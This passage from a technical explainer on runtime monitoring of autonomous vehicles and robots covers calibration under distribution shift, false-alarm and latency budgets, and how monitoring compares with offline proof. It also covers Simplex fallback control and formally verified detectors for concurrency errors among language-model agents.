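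Small changes can use up this allowance. In one test, Zhao and colleagues added random noise to a simulated F-16's altitude, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 feet in testing. They estimated ε at 14.2%. The target was a correct bound in 80% of runs, which the direct method reached only in its adjusted version. A 95% target would have been impossible. In another test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a box, show it to an inspector and put it down. Moving the range of the box's starting positions by 1 cm in each horizontal direction gave an ε of 5.1%, also too high for a 95% target.

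The method also needs a value for ε. To check their guarantee, Zhao and colleagues estimated ε from hundreds of runs under the new conditions, but an engineer with that many new runs could calibrate on them instead. For practical use, they suggest treating ε as a tuning parameter.

In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to groups of machines, with rules that also cover the connections between them. They tested it on simulated drone swarms. Their examples of changes in conditions include a drone that deliberately departs from the common control strategy.

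If the change affects only how often each situation occurs, another option is to weight the calibration runs. Suppose 10% of the recorded trips were on wet roads, but 30% of trips now are. Each wet trip should then count three times as much as before, and each dry trip 0.78 times as much. In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a small set of runs from the new conditions to estimate such weights for rules learned from data. Weighting cannot make up for a situation that is missing from the recordings, such as icy roads if none of the calibration trips were on ice.

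### Rates per check and per run

A false alarm rate is hard to interpret without its unit, because a low rate per check can mean many false alarms per hour. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 0.1% of these checks cause a false alarm, the monitor raises 36 an hour. If the errors were independent, a ten-minute trip would have a 0.25% chance of passing without one. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in an hour at 5% would require a rate of about one in 700,000 checks.

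Real errors tend to cluster. If low sun confuses the camera for 3.6 s, it can produce all 36 alarms in a single episode, which the driver experiences as one disturbance. Calibrating on each run's highest score avoids this problem because it counts a run with 36 false alarms once.

Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, measured the downside of the stricter guarantee. Their monitor estimates from images whether a vehicle or robot has obeyed a rule over the last few steps, and reports compliance only if the estimated margin is large enough. They calibrated the monitor in two ways, both with a δ of 10%. The first used the largest error in each run, so that there would be a 90% probability that every bound in a new run was correct. The second used the error at one random moment in each run, which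 gives that probability only for the bound at a random moment.

The rule required enough free space in front over the last five steps, and nearly every moment in the tests was safe. At a simulated pedestrian crossing, the better of their two designs cleared 96.7% of moments with the random-moment calibration but 49.8% with the whole-run calibration, which gives the stronger guarantee. On traffic recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, the figures were 96.9% and 75.4%.

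### Rare anomalies

Even a low false alarm rate per run can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one run in 1,000 is anomalous, and the monitor detects 95% of anomalies and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal runs. In 100,000 runs:

- There are 100 anomalous runs, and the monitor detects 95 of them.
- There are 99,900 normal runs, and the monitor raises a false alarm on 4,995 of them.

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 1.9%, are correct. Detecting every anomaly would raise this to 2.0%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, and calibrating for that rate takes more than 1,000 normal runs.

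Whether 53 false alarms per detected anomaly are acceptable depends on what the car does after each alarm. They may be tolerable if the car only slows down slightly for a second. If it stops on a motorway each time, the false alarms could cause more accidents than the detections prevent. People also respond more slowly to an alarm that is nearly always wrong.

### The time budget

A correct alarm can still come too late. As the first section showed, a car driving at a constant 20 m/s toward an obstacle 60 m away has 1.75 s before the gap shrinks to its braking distance of 25 m. Every step from when the obstacle appears to when the brakes start to slow the car has to fit into this time. The table uses plausible values for a monitor that requires three consecutive readings to agree.

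| Stage | Time used | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle comes into view at 60 m | – | 1.75 s |
| Wait for the next reading | up to 0.1 s | 1.65 s |
| Process the reading and run the check | up to 0.1 s | 1.55 s |
| Confirm with two more readings | 0.2 s | 1.35 s |
| Brakes respond | 0.3 s | 1.05 s |

If the sensors are exact and the speed is constant, the car then stops with 21 m to spare. With the worst sensor errors and a car that might accelerate fully, the starting budget is about 1.2 s, as calculated earlier, of which 0.5 s remains.

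Confirmation greatly reduces false alarms if the errors are independent. At the 99% limit from the previous section, single readings cause a false alarm every 10 s on average, but three readings in a row exceed the limit by chance only about once in a million checks, or once every 28 hours. But a camera blinded for a second would still trigger the alarm, because it produces ten bad readings in a row.

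Requiring three readings in a row above the limit can delay the alarm by more than the two extra readings. If each reading during a real anomaly has an 80% chance of exceeding the limit, it takes 1.25 readings on average to get one above it, but about 4.8 to get three in a row. The difference is roughly 0.35 s, in which the car travels 7 m.

The car has time for that if the obstacle comes into view at 60 m, but not if it appears from behind a bend at 35 m. The car then has 0.5 s before it must start slowing down, and waiting for a reading, processing it and engaging the brakes can take all of that time. The car stops just in time if it brakes without confirmation, but if it waits for two confirming readings, it travels another 4 m before braking and hits the obstacle at 8 m/s (29 km/h). A monitor can therefore set the number of confirming readings according to the time left, and act on a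 single reading when there is no time for a second.

The cumulative sum described in the previous section has the same problem. It took 1.2 s to detect a misaligned gap sensor. Processing takes another 0.1 s and the brakes need 0.3 s, which leaves only 0.15 s of the 1.75 s budget.

A monitor can also save time by starting a mild, reversible response at the first suspicious reading and the full response after confirmation. The car could brake gently while it waits, so a false alarm would slow it only slightly.

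The full response may take longer than braking. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, notes that stopping immediately can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in contact with a person, and suggests moving to the state of least risk for the task instead. If a robot needs 2 s to put down a load, its time budget should include those 2 s.

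### What an evaluation should report

Accuracy, the share of runs that a monitor classifies correctly, is misleading when anomalies are rare. In the example with 100,000 runs, the monitor is correct on 95%, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would be correct on 99.9%. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by giving normal and failed runs equal weight, but it doesn't show how many alarms are false in operation or whether they come in time.

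A monitor can miss many unsafe moments even when nearly all the moments it clears are safe, as a result from Hoxha and colleagues shows. When their monitor was calibrated on random moments, 98.5% of the moments it cleared for one rule on the Waymo recordings were safe. But 96% of all moments were safe anyway, and the monitor wrongly cleared 31.9% of the unsafe ones. The 10% guarantee still held because these errors made up only about 1.3% of all moments. When calibrated on whole runs, the monitor cleared no unsafe moments, but it cleared only 52% of all moments.

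An evaluation should therefore report at least four figures:

- **Misses.** This is the share of anomalies without an alarm in time to act. The number of anomalies tested matters as well: if a monitor detects all of 20 failures, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.
- **False alarms per hour of normal operation.** Alarms from one continuous disturbance should count as one episode, and the evaluation should state how it groups them.
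- **Lead time.** This is the time from the alarm to the last moment at which the response still works. Measuring to the collision instead is misleading. At 20 m/s, an alarm 1 s before the collision comes when the gap is 20 m, which is 5 m too late to stop. The shortest lead times matter more than the average, because a few very early warnings can hide many late ones.
- **Worst-case latency.** This is the longest time from a reading to the resulting alarm. If one check in 1,000 takes 0.4 s instead of 0.05 s, the average barely changes. At ten checks a second, though, such a delay occurs every 100 s on average, and the car travels 8 m during it.

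These figures have to come from the same threshold and the same version of the monitor. Otherwise an evaluation could combine the few misses of a sensitive setting with the few false alarms of a less sensitive one, although no single monitor achieves both.

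## How runtime monitoring differs from offline verification

A runtime monitor checks a single run of a system as it happens, and only as far ahead as the monitor's horizon, whereas offline verification is done on a model of the system before deployment and is meant to cover every run the model allows.

In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, König, Heinzemann and colleagues show how much an offline search can cover. They applied model checking to a motorway planner under development by Bosch and Volkswagen's software company, Cariad, which decides when the car accelerates, brakes or changes lane. Their tools translate the planner's C++ code into a logical model and connect it to a traffic model in which every other vehicle can take any of 15 accelerations each second and can start or abandon a lane change. With three other vehicles, the accelerations alone allow 15³ = 3,375 combinations per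 second, or more than 10³⁵ sequences in ten seconds. The model checker can cover them because it represents whole sets of states by formulas instead of listing them. It found two safety-relevant bugs in development versions and, for each violation, produced an example that engineers could replay in a simulator.

The result applies only to the model, in which the sensors are perfect, the car carries out every command exactly and the road has three straight lanes. Other drivers in the model do only things that the car could survive by staying in its lane and braking immediately at up to 8 m/s². On the wet road from the earlier example, where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², a planner that passed every check could still cause a crash. A monitor in the car has imperfect sensors and little time, but it can measure the road and traffic that the car actually meets.

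| | Runtime monitoring | Offline proof | Testing and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs covered | The current run and its possible continuations up to the horizon | Every run the model allows | The runs that engineers or a search program tried |
| When the answer comes | During the run | Before deployment | Before deployment |
| Computing time | Usually milliseconds, at every check | Seconds to hours or more, for each version | As much as the budget allows |
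| Surroundings | Measured, with errors | Assumed | Chosen or simulated |
| Meaning of a good result | No violation so far, or none possible within the horizon | No violation ever, if the system stays within the model | No violation in the cases tried |
| Result if something is wrong | An alarm, possibly too late | An example to fix before deployment | A recorded failure to fix before deployment |

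Testing also happens before deployment, but it proves nothing about untested cases. König and colleagues note that carmakers rely mainly on huge numbers of test drives, and that proving safety this way could take an impractical amount of driving. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million km, a company would have to drive them 300 million km without a fatal crash, and a new software version could invalidate the result.

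Engineers can search for failures more efficiently in simulation than with random test drives. A search program simulates a run, measures how close the car came to a violation and changes the conditions to reduce that margin. If the controller brakes slightly too late at high speeds, each faster run ends closer to the obstacle, and the search can follow this trend to a crash. But if the controller fails only when two messages arrive in the same millisecond, the margins in other runs don't guide the search toward that case, and it may never try it. A simulated crash proves that the simulated system has a fault, but the system may still have faults if the search finds no crash.

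### What a finite trace can settle

Rules such as "the car never collides" describe runs without a fixed end, but a monitor has only a finite trace. Tian's monitors evaluate such a trace using the model runs that are consistent with it. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) instead considers every infinite continuation of the trace. The verdict is *true* if all continuations satisfy the rule, *false* if all violate it, and *unknown* otherwise.

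A monitor can never confirm the rule "the car never collides", because however long the car has driven without a collision, it could still collide later. The verdict stays unknown until a collision makes it permanently false. The rule "the car eventually reaches its goal" becomes permanently true when the car arrives, but no finite trace can make it false, because a car that hasn't arrived could still arrive later.

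Some rules can never get a final verdict. Bartocci and colleagues give the pattern "whenever p holds, q holds later". For example, a rule might say that every emergency call eventually gets an answer. An unanswered call might still get an answer, and even if every call so far has had one, the next might not. By a widely studied definition from Pnueli and Zaks, a rule is *monitorable* if every finite trace has some continuation that would lead to a final verdict, so the rule about emergency calls is not monitorable.

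If a requirement sets a deadline, such as an answer to every call within 30 s, the monitor can report a violation when the deadline passes without an answer. If a requirement covers only a limited run, such as "no collision during this trip", the monitor can confirm it once the car parks without having collided. For programs that may stop at any time, Bartocci and colleagues describe monitors with two extra verdicts, "currently true" and "currently false", which later events can overturn.

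Many practical rules combine both types. A finite trace can refute one part of "Reach the goal without colliding on the way" (no collision before arrival) but not the other (eventual arrival). *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives a new proof, checked with the proof assistant Isabelle, of the classic theorem that every rule about infinite runs splits in this way.

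A monitor can't always work out its verdict on a combined rule from its verdicts on the parts. Amjad and colleagues use rules of the form "eventually a, or eventually not a". If a stands for "the car is braking", the rule is true before the run begins, because the car must be either braking or not braking in its first state, but the verdict on each half is still unknown. Some monitors avoid combining verdicts by rewriting the rule after each state into whatever remains to be checked. For example, if the car must brake within two steps and doesn't brake in the first, the remaining rule is that it must brake in the next one. Amjad and colleagues prove that this technique gives the right verdicts if the monitor can simplify the rewritten rules well enough. For instance, it would have to recognise that "eventually a, or eventually not a" is always true.

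A proof over a model can settle questions that a trace leaves open. An induction like the earlier one for the braking check can prove that a car never collides. A model checker can refute "the robot eventually reaches its goal" by finding a loop. If a delivery robot can go back and forth between two dead ends, the model has an infinite run in which the robot never arrives. A monitor on that robot would record only a finite number of turns, so without a model its verdict would remain unknown.

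### Proving safety and monitoring the assumptions

An offline proof has the form "if these assumptions hold, the system is safe". A monitor can check during operation whether they do. Aniculaesei, Arnsberger and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, applied this idea to a delivery robot. They wanted to guarantee *passive safety*, which means that no collision happens while the robot is moving. Their method has two steps before deployment and two during operation:

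1. Engineers model the robot and the obstacles as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. A moving obstacle can choose any speed up to an assumed maximum each time it moves.
2. The model checker UPPAAL checks every run of this model. Whenever an obstacle occupies the next position in the robot's lane, the robot must already have stopped.
3. During operation, a monitor compares the real obstacles with the assumed maximum speed.
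4. If an obstacle is faster, the proof no longer applies, and the robot goes into a passively safe state, normally by braking.

In one example, the robot assumes that obstacles move at a maximum speed of 0.2, so the proof covers an obstacle that moves at up to 0.15 but not one that moves at up to 0.25.

The monitor doesn't have to search for collisions, because UPPAAL has already done so for every speed up to the limit. But an assumption can fail too late for the robot to react. The robot brakes when the gap shrinks to its braking distance, plus the distance the obstacle could cover while the robot stops, plus a small buffer. Suppose the car in the earlier examples uses this rule at 20 m/s, without the buffer, and assumes obstacles approach at no more than 5 m/s. It needs 2.5 s and 25 m to stop, so it starts braking at a gap of 25 + 5 × 2.5 = 37.5 m. If an obstacle approaches at 8 m/s, the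 car needs to start braking at 45 m.

If an obstacle comes into view at 60 m, already moving at 8 m/s, the monitor detects the broken assumption with 15 m to spare. But if the obstacle approaches at 4 m/s and speeds up to 8 m/s when the gap is 40 m, the assumption holds until it is too late. Even if the car brakes immediately, it is still moving at 4 m/s when the two collide.

The monitor protects only against the failures it checks for. It would not detect worn brakes, even though the proof also depends on the braking distance. Aniculaesei and colleagues had to rewrite their UPPAAL models as Python code to run the robot, and the proof would not cover an error in that code.

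ModelPlex, which Mitsch and Platzer published in 2014, checks the model more broadly. According to Aniculaesei and colleagues, it uses a theorem prover to derive three monitors from a model of the machine and its controller.

The *model monitor* checks whether the system has behaved as the model allows. The car's model says that the speed v changes to v′ = v + 0.1a in 0.1 s, where the acceleration a is constant and lies between −8 and +2 m/s². The gap shrinks from g to g′ by the average speed times 0.1 s. The monitor can't measure a directly, but eliminating it leaves two conditions that contain only measured values:

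v − 0.8 ≤ v′ ≤ v + 0.2 and g − g′ = 0.05 × (v + v′).

A proof about this model covers any step that meets both conditions. If the gap shrinks faster, for example because the obstacle is moving, the second condition fails. With noisy sensors, the monitor has to allow a range of values, as in set-based estimation.

The *controller monitor* checks whether the model's controller could have given a particular command. Suppose the proof allows the car to accelerate only if it could still stop after 0.1 s of full acceleration. At 20 m/s, the car would cover 2.01 m in that time and then need 25.50 m to stop. The monitor therefore rejects a command to accelerate when the gap is below 27.51 m. It can do this before the car carries out the command, whereas the model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened.

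The *prediction monitor* calculates the worst effect a command could have if the real motion differs from the model by a limited amount. If the engine might deliver 3 m/s² instead of 2, the car needs a gap of 27.77 m. A command to accelerate when the gap is 27.6 m would therefore pass the controller monitor but fail the prediction monitor.

### Looking up a safe region

For the stationary obstacle, the offline result is a single formula, v²/16, and the monitor only has to compare it with the gap. Systems with more variables rarely have such a formula. Engineers can instead compute a safe region offline and store it, and the monitor then only tests whether the current state is inside that region.

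The region is usually an *invariant set*, meaning that a system inside it never leaves as long as the model is correct. If the set contains no unsafe states, checking once that the system is inside it rules out any future violation. A monitor with such a set can therefore confirm the property "never collide", which it could not do from the trace alone.

In *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance*, Nenchev and Sotiriadis (2026) apply this idea to a robot that must keep revisiting every part of an area. Each part has an uncertainty value that falls while the robot observes it and rises otherwise. The monitor must warn before any value exceeds its limit.

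A safe set for the whole area has one dimension for each part, plus those for the robot's position and movement, so it soon becomes too large to compute. Nenchev and Sotiriadis therefore compute a separate set for each part and require the current state to be in all of them. The savings were large even with only two parts:

| | Two separate sets | One set for both parts |
|---|---|---|
| Offline computing time | 2.4 s and 3.4 s | 3,319 s |
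| Pieces needed to describe the set | 12 and 18 | 610 |
| Time per check | 0.03 ms | 1 ms |

They then tested the monitor on a real robot in a labyrinth with ten parts. Each set took between 111 and 154 s to compute, and checking all ten took 0.3 ms. The single set would have been impossible to compute. The robot kept circling in one area and neglected two parts. The monitor raised the alarm well before the uncertainty in those parts reached the limit, and there were no false alarms, but each configuration had only three trials.

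Nenchev and Sotiriadis also prove that the separate checks give the same answer as the single set. The proof assumes that the uncertainties don't affect one another, which would be wrong if, for instance, wind blew smoke across several parts of a forest. It also requires each set to be safe whatever the robot does next. Taken literally, this condition is too strict to be useful, because the robot could stay away from a part forever, and any uncertainty above zero would eventually exceed the limit. The computed sets contain many usable states, so they seem to satisfy a weaker condition.

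If that condition requires only that, for each part, some movement would keep its uncertainty within the limit, the separate checks can miss a failure. In the two-part example, the limit is 4, and uncertainty grows by 15% per second. Suppose both uncertainties are 3 and the robot is halfway between the two parts, 2 s from being able to observe either. If it goes to one part, that part's uncertainty peaks at 3.97 and then falls, but the other's reaches 4.56 after 3 s. The robot could keep either part within the limit but not both, so each separate check would pass even though a violation is inevitable.

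### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* combines a monitor with a verified fallback, and switches to it while it can still keep the system safe. It has three components:

- A *performance controller*, which normally runs the system. It can be a neural network or a human operator, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
- A *backup controller*, which is simpler and which engineers have verified within a known safe region.
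- A *decision module*, which hands control to the backup before the system reaches a state from which the backup could not recover.

A small safe region makes the decision module intervene too often. Abate and colleagues let the performance controller leave the region if it first supplies a sequence of commands that leads back into it. The decision module simulates the sequence and stores it if it does return the system to the region. If the performance controller can't supply a valid sequence at the next step, the system carries out the stored one and then switches to the backup. This works like a fail-safe trajectory, but it also handles rules about the order of events, because the safe region includes how far the system has progressed through the rule.

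The method covers only rules whose violation can be shown by a finite trace. To guarantee that a robot eventually reaches its goal, engineers would have to make the backup a complete, verified controller capable of getting it there, which is the work the architecture is meant to avoid.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, enlarge a delivery robot's safe region by adapting it to the robot's surroundings. The robot must stay within 1 m of a planned path. How far it can stray and still recover depends on how sharply the path bends. A region that is safe for every possible bend is small, so they compute one region for each range of curvature.

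Offline, they first find a small area around the path from which the backup controller always steers the robot back to the path. They then divide all combinations of distance and heading error into cells, and compute every state the robot could reach from each cell. A cell is safe if the robot stays within 1 m of the path and enters the small area within 3.5 s. If a cell fails, they split it and test the pieces. This took about 100 minutes for each version of the backup controller.

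During operation, the decision module estimates the curvature of the path ahead and keeps only the cells that are safe for every curvature in that range. It then predicts the robot's state after the proposed command. If that state is outside the remaining cells, the backup takes over. With two backup controllers, the module approves a command if this check passes for either one. Each decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than a tenth of the 50 ms between commands.

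The guarantee does not cover changes in the path's curvature. A robot may start in a cell that is safe for both left-hand and right-hand bends, but it moves as it recovers. If the path bends the other way during recovery, the robot may have already left the cells that are safe for the new bend. The curvature estimate can also be wrong. Averaging over a long stretch can hide a sharp bend, while averaging over a short one makes the estimate sensitive to noise.

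In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, Jäger and colleagues reversed the performance controller's steering for 3 s. The robot stayed within 0.98 m of the path, even though the module looked only 0.05 s ahead. They then repeated the test on a real robot and in a more realistic simulator that includes wheel slip. The table shows the greatest distance from the path in any test. The simulation used one bend, while the real robot drove round three bends.

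| Look-ahead | Realistic simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The model in the proof omits wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. A longer look-ahead compensated for this, but Jäger and colleagues found the necessary length by experiment. The evidence that the robot is safe at 0.75 s therefore comes from a limited number of test runs, not from the 100 minutes of offline computation. The researchers suggest including the missing effects in the offline analysis so that a proof could determine the look-ahead.

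The more permissive setup was also riskier. In the simulation that matched the proof, using two backup controllers let the robot stray 0.44 m on average before a backup took over, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m for each one alone. On the real robot with a look-ahead of 0.5 s, all three violations of the 1 m limit happened when both were in use.

In a final test, the performance controller was a neural network trained to imitate a human operator. With a look-ahead of 0.6 s, the robot completed three runs on an urban track and stayed within 0.41 m of the path. The backup took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 s, not counting the start and end of each run, where jumps in the planned path triggered it.

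### Verifying the monitor itself

A monitor is itself a program and can contain bugs. Because it is usually much smaller than the system it checks, proving it correct is often easier. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, does this for systems in which several language-model agents share data and tools. An agent may take seconds or minutes to generate its next action, and others can change the shared data in the meantime. The detectors look for four problems in the log:

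- *Stale generation.* An agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June, another changes the date to the 21st, and the first then books a flight for the 14th.
- *Phantom tool.* An agent plans to use a tool that someone removes before the agent can call it.
- *Causal cascade.* An agent's work remains in place although it depends on another agent's work that the system has since cancelled.
- *Reordered effects.* An agent's actions take effect in a different order from the one it intended.

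Khan formally defined each problem and used Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs, to check the detectors against these definitions. For stale generation, phantom tools and reordered effects, the proof shows that the detector reports a problem exactly when the log matches the definition, so a bug in the detector's code cannot cause a false alarm or a miss under that definition.

The proof is weaker for cascades because many logs don't record which actions depend on which. The detector instead looks for any value that an agent read but no recorded, uncancelled action wrote. Every cascade that leaves dependent work in place involves such a value, but so does reading harmless data that existed before logging began. The detector therefore catches all of these cascades but can raise false alarms.

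A detector can be proven correct and still report harmless events, because the proof can't show that the detector's definition of a problem captures real harm. The stale-generation detector reports a problem whenever the value an agent read differs from the new one, even if the agent would have made the same decision with either. When Khan reran agents with the new value, the share that changed their decision ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on their role. The proof also doesn't guarantee detection when the log is incomplete, or when an agent makes a mistake using up-to-date information, such as booking the wrong flight.

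Khan also verified code that prevents stale generation. When an agent is about to save its work, the program checks whether the data the agent read have changed, and cancels the operation if so. The proof covers the function that makes this decision, but applies only where the program calls it. One version skipped the check for operations that changed no data, and in one type of task about 3% of operations were stale and went undetected. The proofs for the surrounding software describe one operation at a time and assume that the software's locks work correctly when several run at once.

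Khan is an independent researcher, and the work is a preprint. The proofs require less trust in the author than the experiments do, because anyone can rerun Verus on the published code. People still need to review the definitions, since Verus can check only whether the code matches them.

### Replacing proof, or reporting failures late

Monitoring checks the real system instead of an idealised model, but it is not a full replacement for offline proof, because most of the monitors in this section need some offline analysis to warn early. The delivery robot's monitor relies on UPPAAL's result for every obstacle speed up to the limit, and the Simplex decision module relies on stored safe cells. Without such a result or a forward search, a monitor for "never collide" could report a violation only when the collision happened.

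A monitor also can't provide a safe response when none exists. If the planner at Bosch and Cariad had gone into service with its two bugs, a monitor might have stopped the car each time one of them created a dangerous situation. Finding the bugs offline let the developers fix them before anyone was in the car.

Some monitors can warn of a failure or prevent it. The surveillance monitor warned before the limit was reached, Khan's check cancels an operation before it saves outdated work, and ModelPlex's controller monitor can reject a command before the machine carries it out. The criticism that monitors only report failures after they have happened does apply to a monitor that has only a rule and a trace.

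The criticism applies again when the offline result doesn't match reality. With a look-ahead of 0.05 s, the decision module of Jäger and colleagues let the real robot enter states that were recoverable only in the model. The module never compares its predictions with where the robot ends up. A residual test or a model monitor could make that comparison at every step, and might have shown that the safe region was wrong for this robot before the robot was 11 m off the path.
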